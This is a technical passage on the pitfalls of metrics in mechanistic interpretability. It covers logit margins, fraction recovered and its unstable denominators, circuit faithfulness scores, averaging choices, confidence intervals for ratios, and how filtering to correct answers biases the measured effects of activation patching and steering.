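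Using the margin over the strongest rival removes the need to choose a wrong answer for comparison, but the strongest rival can change. If Paris, the correct answer, stays at 5 while an ablation lowers London from 8 to 2, Rome becomes the strongest rival at 3, and Paris's margin rises from −3 to 2. The margin rises by 5 although London's logit falls by 6, so the effects no longer add. The ablation also makes the model answer correctly without raising the logit of Paris.

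### Damage that produces a default answer

Damage can also push a model towards one particular answer. When that answer is correct, accuracy itself rises. Li, Li and colleagues showed this in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (October 2026) while examining claims that a model's early layers are specialised for some task.

They compared GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions, with Wikitext, a set of encyclopedia articles. In three models, they disturbed either the first or the last third of the layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average. They then scored the models on a hard task, predicting the token three places beyond the visible text. Their measure was

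$$\text{CAI} = (D_{\text{early}}^{\text{maths}} - D_{\text{early}}^{\text{prose}}) - (D_{\text{late}}^{\text{maths}} - D_{\text{late}}^{\text{prose}})$$

where $D$ is the drop in the score. A positive value would suggest that early layers matter especially for maths. Measured by top-1 accuracy, the share of positions where the most probable token is the correct one, it was positive in all three models, at 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

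The positive result came entirely from whitespace. In the maths solutions, the space before a number is often a token of its own. At this distance, the undisturbed models predicted only about 2% of whitespace tokens in the maths text correctly, and disturbing their late layers raised this to between 79% and 95%. Accuracy rose because the disturbed models predicted a space at 70% to 91% of all positions in the maths text, whatever the correct token was, not because they had become better at predicting maths. This false improvement made $D_{\text{late}}^{\text{maths}}$ negative for whitespace, which made the early layers look special. When Li and colleagues excluded whitespace, the CAI became negative in every model.

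They also computed the CAI with the log-probability of the correct token in place of accuracy:

| Model | Metric | All tokens | Whitespace | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Top-1 accuracy | +0.026 | +0.464 | −0.008 |
| | Log-probability | −1.031 | +0.444 | −1.062 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Top-1 accuracy | +0.042 | +0.797 | −0.008 |
| | Log-probability | +0.141 | +1.448 | −0.266 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-1 accuracy | +0.041 | +0.682 | −0.002 |
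| | Log-probability | +0.249 | +0.961 | −0.046 |

Across all tokens, accuracy suggests that Qwen's early layers are specialised for maths, while log-probability suggests the opposite. The two metrics agree on the sign in every model when whitespace and content words are analysed separately. They presumably disagree across all tokens partly because models rarely predict a content word correctly three tokens ahead, so accuracy on these words can fall only slightly, while their log-probability can fall a long way.

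Switching to log-probability alone would not have avoided the mistake, since the result for all tokens stays positive in Llama and Gemma. It became negative in all three models only when Li and colleagues gave both texts the same mix of token types, using Wikitext's proportions. The CAI for whitespace was also positive, at 1.6 to 3.4 logits, when measured as the margin over the strongest rival. The disturbance moved the logits towards a space, so a continuous metric shows the shift too. To find out that the space was a default answer, researchers have to look at which tokens the damaged model predicts.

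### Influence on a preference and a mechanism for success

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to handle words such as "not" and "cannot". Their score is the log-probability of a target word after an affirmative prompt minus its log-probability after the negated version. They count a negative score as success and a positive one as failure. By this standard, the model failed on 100% of sentences about capital cities and 60% of the sentences about abilities that they used to find the heads.

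Ablating the heads they selected raised the score on the ability sentences, making the failure worse, while ablating random heads had little effect. They conclude that these middle-layer heads implement the logic of negation. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, the same ablation lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, a slight improvement. A general flattening of the output could produce a change this small.

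The comparison with random heads is fair evidence that the selected heads influence how GPT-2 small's preference for a word differs between affirmative and negated sentences. It is poor evidence about how the model gets negation right, because the model gets negation wrong on most of these sentences. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that in their own sentences the heads may mainly favour affirmative statements. If so, ablating the heads should have lowered the score on those sentences, but the score rose.

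An effect on a failed task may not be specific to that task, either. In Huang's study, GPT-2 small never got a sum right. Ablating the heads selected for their effect on copying still lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by about two-thirds as much as it lowered the log-probability on the copying task.

Al Mofael and colleagues' sentences about driving vehicles would be a better place to look for a mechanism, because the model failed on only 25% of them. If the selected heads are responsible for the model's success on the rest, ablating them should turn many of the negative scores positive. Flattening would mostly bring those scores closer to zero.

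## Fraction recovered and its unstable denominator

An effect of 1 logit may be most of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs on one prompt and a tenth of it on another. Researchers therefore often divide a patch's effect by this gap to get the fraction recovered. This works well when the gap is large. When a model is weak at the task, the gap is often close to zero or negative, so the fraction can be enormous or have the wrong sign. It can also reach 100% for a patch that restores a mistake.

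### From an effect to a fraction

Suppose we want a score that is 0 when the patched run matches the corrupted run and 1 when it matches the clean run, with equal changes in the metric counting equally. Only one straight line fits:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the invented Eiffel Tower example, the two runs differed by 8 logits and the patch moved the output by 3, so $R = 3/8 \approx 0.38$. When researchers copy corrupted activations into a clean run instead, they usually report the fraction lost, $1 - R$.

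Adding a constant to the metric, or multiplying it by a constant, doesn't change $R$. This is the main reason to divide. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026), for example, patches three models that judge whether two passages have the same author. One model averages the token vectors in each passage and scores the similarity of the two averages, which is at most 1. Another finds the best match for each token and adds up the similarities, over passages of about 130 tokens. Restoring a layer changed the first model's score by about a tenth as much as the second's. This difference is weak evidence about which model depends more on the layer, because the two scores have different scales.

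The denominator matters less when researchers only want to rank components, because dividing every effect by the same positive gap doesn't change the order. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used a score of this kind to find the attention head that matters most when Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. They found that patching transfers the position of the answer, not its value. If they patch from a clean prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answers 3, because 60 came first in the clean prompt. They measure the logit of 3 minus the logit of 10 in all three runs. But 3 does not occur in the clean prompt, so the clean run isn't a natural endpoint for this measure, and they describe the denominator as only a rough scale. Their score can rank heads, but a value of 1 would not mean full recovery.

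### Faithfulness over many circuit sizes

Faithfulness has the same form as fraction recovered, with the circuit in place of the patched run and the fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run. A search method usually scores every component or connection and keeps those above some threshold, so it produces a different circuit for each threshold. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore summarise faithfulness over many sizes:

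$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the model's connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and join the points with straight lines.

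CPR and CMD suit different aims. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out components that favour the wrong one. This raises CPR, which is meant to reward components that help performance. It also raises CMD, because the circuit behaves differently from the model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour.

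A small denominator affects both CPR and CMD. If the logit difference is 0.2 in the full model and 0.1 in the fully ablated one, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 has a faithfulness of 4. Mueller and colleagues say that they cannot bound CPR or CMD without losing information, because the best and worst values are hard to anticipate in a realistic network. The straight-line method puts about 85% of the weight on the three largest circuit sizes, but a faithfulness of 40 at a size of 1% would still add 0.3 to CPR.

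If the full model does worse than the ablated one, CPR gives the wrong circuits higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit difference is −1 and the ablated model's is 0. A circuit with a logit difference of −1 reproduces the mistake and has a faithfulness of 1, while a circuit with a logit difference of +1 favours the right answer and has a faithfulness of −1. CMD also ranks the first circuit higher, but this is correct for CMD because its aim is to find circuits that match the model.

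The fully ablated model's score also depends on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an example in which a model names an athlete's sport and the scoring considers only three sports. Mean-ablating the whole model resulted in about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resample ablation reduced accuracy to 0%, because the replacement activations came from prompts about athletes in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport.

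This choice has a larger effect on a weak model. Suppose a full model gets 90% right and a circuit gets 80%. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.82 if the ablated model gets 33% and 0.89 if it gets 0%. If the full model gets only 40% and the circuit 37%, the two values are 0.55 and 0.93. (In a real experiment, the circuit's own accuracy would also change with the type of ablation.)

### A few small gaps can dominate the average

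Suppose a researcher applies the same patch to three prompts:

| Prompt | Clean-corrupted gap | Effect of patch | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The mean of the three fractions is 2.0, which seems to say that the patch restores twice the difference between the runs. The mean effect divided by the mean gap is only 3.5/6.1 ≈ 0.57. The two results differ because the second calculation weights each fraction by its gap:

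$$\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i g_i} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}\, R_i$$

where $e_i$ is the effect on prompt $i$ and $g_i$ is the gap. The third prompt has a weight of 1.6% in the ratio of means, and 33% in the mean of ratios.

Averaging before or after dividing can also change which component looks most important. Suppose one head has effects of 2, 1 and 0 on these prompts and another has effects of 0, 0 and 0.5. The ratio of means gives a fraction recovered of 0.49 for the first head and 0.08 for the second, while the mean of ratios gives 0.33 and 1.67.

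Wang and colleagues originally reported that their well-known 26-head circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the two-name task. They averaged the logit differences over prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's, without subtracting the fully ablated model's logit difference. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported that computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores, with the circuit scoring tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts.

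Small denominators can occur even when the model is very good at the task, as GPT-2 small is here. Its average logit difference is 3.56, but on some prompts the difference could be only 0.01. If the circuit's logit difference on such a prompt is 3, it scores 30,000%. The original score of 87% means that the circuit's average logit difference was about 0.46 lower than the full model's.

The same study found that other choices also affected the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially, while resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The median was well over 100% when connections were ablated at the token positions the circuit specifies, which matches the original hypothesis most closely. The spread between prompts is a separate problem because scores far above 100% can offset scores below zero and produce a good average. The 87% is therefore fair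 evidence that the circuit matches the model's average preference, but poor evidence that it matches the model on a typical prompt.

Dividing the mean effect by the mean gap is usually the better choice, but it can also fail when a model is weak, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 4 and −3.8, and a patch has effects of 2 and −1.5. The patch recovers 0.50 and 0.39 of the gap on the individual prompts. But the mean effect is 0.25 and the mean gap is 0.1, so the ratio of means is 2.5.

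Adding prompts doesn't necessarily stabilize the mean of ratios. If gaps near zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, and the effect of the patch doesn't shrink with the gap, the mean has no finite expected value. A new prompt with a tiny gap can move it a long way, however many prompts came before. The median doesn't have this problem (it is 0.5 in the three-prompt example), but it can hide the effect of a patch that works on only a minority of prompts.

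### When the corrupted run scores higher than the clean run

Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.2 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and that a patch raises it to 0.8. Then

$$R = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.2 - 0.5} = -1$$

The patch made the right answer much more likely, but it scores −1. A patch that lowered the probability to 0.2 would score 1. A negative gap can arise when the model does better on the corrupted prompt. For example, Dahiya and Blondin's early Pythia snapshot did better once they removed the repeated name from the prompt, so taking the edited prompt as the corrupted one gives a gap of −19.5 percentage points.

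Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tried to correct the sign. They studied a three-name version of the task in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which carries information from earlier text in a recurrent state and has no attention heads. They noticed that on prompts the model gets wrong, searching for a high score can favour changes that make the model more wrong. Their remedy was to divide by the absolute value of the gap:

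$$R_{\text{abs}} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}|}$$

They describe the result as 1 when the model acts like the clean run and 0 when it acts like the corrupted run. But if we put the clean run itself into the formula, it scores −1 whenever the gap is negative:

| Run | Probability of correct answer | Usual formula | With absolute value |
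|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| Patched | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |

The usual formula measures how far a patch moves the output towards the clean run. With the absolute value, it instead measures how far the patch moves the output towards the correct answer, in units of the gap. Both are reasonable measures, but the second is no longer a fraction recovered.

If 60% of prompts have positive gaps and 40% have negative ones, the clean run scores 1 on the first group and −1 on the second, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A circuit that reproduced every logit of the full model would also average 0.2, and a researcher who expected 1 would think it had failed. This probably made little difference in the Mamba study, because the model was right on about 96% of prompts. After two rounds of automatic pruning, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had a circuit with an average score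 of 0.84 and an accuracy of 88%. The right comparison for the 0.84 is the clean run's average, which may be a little below 1.

Taking the absolute value also leaves small gaps small. Their code replaces a gap of exactly zero with 1 to prevent division by zero. A patch with an effect of 0.5 therefore scores 0.5 when the gap is zero, but 500 when the gap is 0.001.

### Full recovery of a wrong answer

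A fraction between 0 and 1 can be misleading too. Suppose the logit difference is −1 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The gap is 2, comfortably above zero. A patch that raises the logit difference from −3 to −1 recovers 100% of the gap, but the wrong answer is still 2.7 times as probable as the right one.

To see how much a patch must recover before the right answer catches up with the wrong one, set the patched logit difference to zero:

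$$R_{\text{tie}} = \frac{-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, with logit differences of 4 and −4, $R_{\text{tie}}$ is 0.5. With −1 and −3 it is 1.5, so a patch has to raise the logit difference above the clean run's value by half the gap before the right answer ties with the wrong one. Whenever the gap is positive and the clean run gives the wrong answer a higher logit, $R_{\text{tie}}$ is above 1.

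Such a patch may still carry information about the prompt. For example, if the clean prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, the patch might make "Paris" more likely without making it the model's answer. This would be evidence that the component influences the preference for "Paris", as with the heads in Al Mofael and colleagues' study of negation. Readers can't tell from "100% recovered" that the model answered incorrectly in all three runs, so the clean and corrupted values need to appear next to the fraction.

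### Dropping pairs, keeping extreme values and counting ranks

A simple remedy for small gaps is to drop the pairs that have them. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) did this when testing whether Qwen2.5-7B uses an internal count of the symbols it has seen to predict the next symbol in a random two-symbol sequence. They made pairs of prompts with different counts, copied a small learned part of the activation from one prompt to the other, and computed the fraction recovered. Dropping the pairs with small gaps left 229 of the original 256.

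At layer 24, the learned part recovered 0.880 of the gap (95% interval 0.814 to 0.946), while a random part of matched size recovered −0.047. The filter doesn't use the patched runs, so it can't by itself explain this difference. But the result applies only to pairs for which the two counts clearly changed the model's output. The filter excludes about a tenth of the pairs here, but it could exclude most of them for a weak model.

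The choice of cut-off can also change the result. In the three-prompt example, a cut-off of 0.05 logits keeps all three prompts and gives a mean fraction of 2.0, while a cut-off of 0.2 drops the third and gives 0.5. The result can also depend on whether the cut-off applies to the gap or to its absolute size, because a gap of −2 is dropped under the first rule and kept under the second.

Clipping every fraction to the range from 0 to 1 makes the average look reasonable, but it hides negative gaps and makes noise look like an effect. If a useless patch scores 0.4 on half the prompts and −0.4 on the other half, clipping raises its average from 0 to 0.2. Noise of this size is more likely when gaps are small, so clipping inflates the scores of useless patches most in weak models.

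*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) reports unclipped scores. The study examined how two vision-language models read values off bar charts, and compared each chart with a version in which one bar was a tick taller or shorter. In Qwen2.5-VL, patching the part of the image where the bar's height had changed recovered 0.783 of the gap on average, against 0.328 for the unchanged part of the bar. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.430 to 0.478.

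They also checked that no gap was smaller than 0.000001 in absolute size. That rules out division by zero but not instability, since a gap of 0.001 would pass the check and turn an effect of 0.5 into a fraction of 500. Their results are more stable because they kept only pairs for which both models read both charts correctly. The clean run then normally favours the original value and the corrupted run favours the new one, so the gap is the sum of two positive margins and can be close to zero only if both are. Leaving the scores unclipped does no harm here, but it would have left the averages unstable if the models had often been wrong.

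Kulumba and colleagues avoided the denominator in their study of authorship. Each test consists of a passage, a second passage by the same authors and a third by different authors. They copied activations from the second passage into the run on the third and first measured the percentage recovered. But one model's scores were so close together that tiny changes produced enormous percentages, so they switched to what they call rank recovery, which is how often the patched model ranked the same-author passage above the other. Chance is 0.5. The model that averages its tokens passed 0.75 at layer 10, while the other two passed it at layers 15 and 16.

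Rank recovery has two drawbacks. First, it uses only the tests that the clean model ranks correctly. In the hardest group, where the third passage shares at least one author with the first, this left between 28 and 33 of 50 tests. Each model also has its own set of correct tests, so the three curves describe slightly different data. Second, a ranking, like accuracy, changes only when a score crosses a threshold. Kulumba and colleagues found it too coarse to follow the gradual changes early in training, so for those snapshots they went back to the percentage recovered, despite its extreme values. Models early in training are usually weak, so neither measure worked well for weak models.

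### The proportion mediated and intervals for ratios

Statisticians met the same problem in mediation analysis, the field from which Vig and colleagues took their method. There, the total effect of a treatment is the sum of a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through some intermediate variable. The proportion mediated is

$$\text{proportion mediated} = \frac{\text{indirect effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

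In activation patching, the clean-corrupted gap is the total effect of changing the prompt, and the effect of the patch is the indirect effect through one component. Fraction recovered is therefore a proportion mediated.

The proportion mediated is unstable when the total effect is small, and it is not a true proportion when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In Vig and colleagues' analogy, suppose a drug directly improves patients' health by 5 points, but the aspirin they take for the headaches it causes lowers their health by 4. The total effect is 1 point, so the proportion mediated is −4/1, or −400%. Similarly, a weak model may have some components that strongly favour the right answer and others that strongly favour the wrong one, so the gap can be small because large effects cancel. Reporting effects in logits would reveal this cancellation, whereas fractions would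 only look erratic.

A confidence interval helps to show when a ratio is unreliable. Fieller's method, a standard one for ratios, starts from the fact that if $R$ is the true ratio, then the mean effect minus $R$ times the mean gap should be close to zero. Let $\bar e$ be the mean effect and $\bar g$ the mean gap, with standard errors $s_e$ and $s_g$ and covariance $s_{eg}$. The 95% interval contains every $R$ for which

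$$(\bar e - R\bar g)^2 \le 1.96^2\,(s_e^2 - 2R\,s_{eg} + R^2 s_g^2)$$

If the mean effect is 1 and the mean gap is 2, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3 and, for simplicity, no covariance, the ratio is 0.5 and the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.81. If the mean effect is instead 0.25 and the mean gap 0.5, with the same standard errors, the ratio is still 0.5, but the inequality holds for every $R$ except those between −2.17 and −0.44, so the data are compatible with a fraction recovered of 0, 1 or 100.

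The Fieller interval is finite only if the mean gap differs significantly from zero. In the second case, the gap is 1.67 standard errors from zero, short of the required 1.96. Testing whether the gap is significant is therefore a simple check to make before dividing. Without evidence that the clean and corrupted runs differ on average, the experiment can't establish what fraction of the difference a patch recovers.

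A bootstrap interval is easier to compute. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each prompt's clean, corrupted and patched values have to stay together, because the corrupted value is used to calculate both the effect and the gap. Chlon et al. and Niu et al. both report bootstrap intervals, and Niu et al. use 5,000 resamples.

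Unlike Fieller's method, the percentile bootstrap normally returns two finite numbers, even when the gap might be zero. In the second case above, the mean gap would be negative in roughly 5% of resamples, and the ratio would jump from large positive to large negative values as the gap crossed zero. A researcher can report the share of resamples with a negative gap alongside the interval. If the bootstrap recalculates the mean of ratios, the interval shows how that mean varies, but it doesn't correct for the few prompts with tiny gaps that may dominate the mean.

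### Faithfulness can prefer the worse of two circuits

Faithfulness can rank circuits incorrectly even when the denominator is stable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and found that the more faithful circuit often did not reproduce the model's answers better on new prompts.

Their main faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, on 100 prompts. They judged the circuits by how often the circuits' answers matched the full model's on 100 other prompts, except in a task about comparing years, where they counted correct answers. The agreement test can also be used on a weak model, because it requires the circuit to reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

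They began without any search method. They took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, including the two-name task, and swapped some of their components for others. Under resample ablation, faithfulness preferred the worse circuit in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. They then compared circuits found by four automated search methods on the same tasks:

| Search method | Worse circuit preferred, resample ablation | Average loss in agreement | Worse circuit preferred, zero ablation | Average loss in agreement |
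|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The losses are averages over only the misranked pairs.

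With resample ablation, most of these losses are small, and some reversals with a loss of only 1 percentage point could come from the choice of prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence and agreement need not give the same ranking, since agreement, like accuracy, changes only when an answer flips. But in the tests with edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 reversals under resample ablation had losses of at least 5 points. The losses from zero ablation with Edge-SP are also hard to dismiss.

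Dividing by too small a gap can't be the cause, because KL divergence has no such denominator. Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. Across the circuits from all four search methods, the rate under resample ablation was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the ablation. When a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unusual inputs, and one circuit may perform better on these than another that is closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs whose error persisted on new prompts and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, and the reversal held on prompts they had not used in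 the search.

They tried up to 50 sets per pair, some of which restored 80% of the eligible groups of signals, so the 96 shows that such a set usually exists, not that a typical one would work. But in 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the groups was enough to reverse which circuit looked more faithful.

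## Keeping only the examples the model gets right

Many of the problems described so far come from questions the model gets wrong, so researchers often leave those questions out. A competence filter keeps only the examples, tasks or models on which the clean run succeeds. This makes changes in a logit margin easier to interpret. It also fixes clean accuracy at 100% on the remaining questions, so an intervention that changes any answer can only lower accuracy.

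### Filtering models, tasks and examples

The argument for filtering is that a model which fails at a task has no successful behaviour to explain. Mueller and colleagues apply it to whole models. They hold that a mechanistic analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally do the task well, on the changed prompts as well as the original ones. They report how often four models wrote the right answer to each task in their benchmark, without worked examples:

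| Model | Two-name task | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The multiple-choice questions are very easy. One prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is and lists four colours. GPT-2 small still got only 6% right, though chance was close to zero rather than 25% because the models could write any token. It got 0% on addition, so there are no correct additions to explain. The benchmark's main circuit results include GPT-2 small only for the two-name task.

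Mueller and colleagues also filter individual examples when they test whether particular features store an intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Suppose the model reads "17+25=" and a researcher replaces the features that should hold the carry with their values from "30+47=". That sum has no carry, so the answer should change from 42 to 32. If the model can't add 30 and 47, there is little reason to expect the copied values to represent the right carry. Mueller and colleagues therefore drop every example in which the model is wrong on the original prompt or on any changed prompt used with it.

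Keeping only pairs where the model gets both prompts right discards many pairs when the model is weak. Gemma-2 2B gets 65% of additions right, so 42% of pairs would survive if its errors on the two prompts were independent. Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets 37% right, so 14% would survive under the same assumption. More pairs survive if the model tends to fail on both prompts of a pair.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) filters a set of 12 short tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or past tense, separately for each of six models. The filter uses function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model do the task without examples. Nadaf patched a task in a given model only if the vector produced an average accuracy above 10%. This left 60 cases in each of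 the four Llama and Gemma models, 55 in the instruction-tuned Mistral model and 45 in the base Mistral model.

The threshold applies to accuracy with the vector added, not to clean accuracy. The two are closely correlated (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). But if a study keeps only the tasks on which an intervention works, its later results can't show how often that intervention works in general.

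A threshold of 10% also includes tasks with accuracy near the floor. On spelling words backwards, the vectors reached 3% to 39% accuracy, and patching recovered nothing at any layer in five of the six models. Nadaf concludes that hard tasks have no localised computation to recover. A floor effect would produce much the same result, because a patch can't restore many right answers if the run it comes from contains few. The threshold may also fail to exclude guessing on tasks with few possible answers. Another of the 12 tasks, for example, is naming an object's usual colour. If the most common colour were right for 15% of the objects, a model that always gave that colour would pass.

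Filtering single examples also leaves in lucky guesses. For the model that scores 35% on four-option questions, about 22 of every 35 right answers are lucky guesses. If a filter keeps only pairs where the model gets both prompts right, and the two answers are independent, the model retrieved both answers in only about one in seven of the surviving pairs.

A stricter filter is to ask each question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, and keep it only if the model is right every time. Random guessing passes one question in 256 on average, so more than 97% of the surviving questions would be ones on which this model retrieves the answer. This filter also excludes a model that always answers A, which would look perfect after an ordinary filter because only the quarter of questions whose answer is A would remain.

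### An accuracy filter can make no effect look like damage

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, and an intervention turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Accuracy on the full set stays at 40%. The filter discards the 600 questions the model originally got wrong, including the 40 that the intervention corrects, so accuracy on the remaining 400 falls from 100% to 90%.

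The size of the bias follows from three numbers. Let $a$ be clean accuracy, $b$ the share of right answers that the intervention breaks and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} = (1-a)\,r - a\,b \qquad \Delta_{\text{filtered}} = -b$$

and the difference between them is

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} - \Delta_{\text{filtered}} = (1-a)(b+r)$$

In the example, $b$ is 10% and $r$ is 6.7%, so the difference is 0.6 × 16.7, or 10 points. With the same $b$ and $r$ but a clean accuracy of 95%, the difference would be 0.8 points. The filter therefore does little harm in studies of strong models, where it also removes few questions.

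Lucky guesses make the bias worse. On 1,000 four-option questions, the model that scores 35% retrieves about 133 answers and guesses another 217 correctly. An intervention that leaves the retrieved answers unchanged but makes the model guess afresh on the rest would turn about 163 of the lucky answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. Accuracy would stay at 35% on the full set but fall from 100% to 54% on the filtered set.

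Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The usual remedy is to select with one measurement and use another as the baseline. A researcher can choose the questions with one clean run, then measure clean accuracy in a second run with a new random seed or a reworded prompt. In the guessing example, the second clean run would also score about 54%, so the apparent damage would disappear.

### Counting where each answer goes

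*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) provides a real case in which filtering would have reversed the result. Li and Li studied how models with access to tools respond to a request. The model can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. They trained a classifier to recognise likely errors from the model's activations. When the classifier flagged one, they added a vector intended to move the model to the right action.

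Phi-3.5 chose correctly on 264 of 548 test requests, or 48%. The intervention corrected 107 wrong decisions and broke 52 right ones, a net gain of 55, which raised accuracy to 58%. If the test had included only the 264 requests the model got right without the intervention, accuracy would have fallen from 100% to 80%.

They sort the outcomes into five classes. The table shows their counts for the 293 requests that the classifier flagged, next to one way of completing the invented example:

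| Clean run | After the intervention | Invented example | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 360 | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 52 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 107 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 480 | 47 |
| Wrong | Another wrong answer | 80 | 46 |

The bottom row allows a comparison with random switching. If a wrong answer to a four-option question switches to one of the other three options at random, it becomes right a third of the time. In the invented example, 40 of the 120 wrong answers that changed became right, as expected from random switching. In Phi-3.5, 107 of 153 did, or 70%. This is good evidence that the vector moved decisions towards the right action rather than just changing them at random.

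Accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. Li and Li describe three flight requests where the intervention makes the model ask the user for information instead of calling a search tool. In one, the user left out the departure city, so the change corrects the decision. In another, the model should have declined the request, so both decisions are wrong. In the third, the request was complete, so the change makes a correct decision wrong.

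The share of broken answers depends on the denominator. The 52 broken decisions are 20% of all the correct decisions in the test set, but 56% of the 93 that the classifier flagged. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention broke none of the 211 correct decisions, but the classifier had flagged only six of them, and zero out of six is compatible with a true breakage rate of up to 39% among flagged decisions.

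Because the same questions appear before and after the intervention, the right significance test is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the questions that changed between right and wrong. If an intervention has no net effect on accuracy, it should break about as many answers as it repairs. With $n_b$ broken and $n_r$ repaired answers, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_r - n_b)^2}{n_r + n_b}$$

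For Phi-3.5 the test statistic is 55²/159 ≈ 19, giving a p-value of about 0.00001. In the invented example it is zero, which is correct for accuracy because accuracy did not change, even though the intervention changed 160 answers. The test only detects whether the intervention corrected more answers than it broke, or the reverse, so it can miss an intervention that changes many answers.

The test is meaningless on a filtered set, where no repairs are possible because the model already answers every question correctly. Six broken answers and no repairs give an exact p-value of 0.03, whatever the intervention did to the discarded questions. In the invented example, the 40 broken answers give a p-value of about 2 in a trillion, even though the intervention has no effect on overall accuracy.

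Ignoring repairs can also change which method looks best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, amplified the part of a model's visual representation that lies outside the directions used by its text representation. They report repairs and damage separately, across models that answer questions about images:

| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
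| GeoPID | 21.6% | 4.8% | +4.9 points |
| M3ID | 21.2% | 5.6% | +2.5 points |
| VCD | 18.5% | 6.0% | +1.7 points |
| VTI | 9.2% | 4.6% | −1.0 points |
| DoLa | 18.9% | 11.8% | −2.9 points |

VTI would look like the best method on questions the models already got right, because it breaks the fewest answers. On the full set, VTI lowers accuracy, while GeoPID raises it by nearly five points.

Percentages alone still leave some ambiguity. Accuracy was about 74% before the interventions, so fixing 21.6% of wrong answers and breaking 4.8% of right ones should raise it by about 2 points, not 4.9. The percentages are probably averages over models and benchmarks with very different starting accuracies, which would explain the discrepancy. Raw counts for all five classes would let readers check this.

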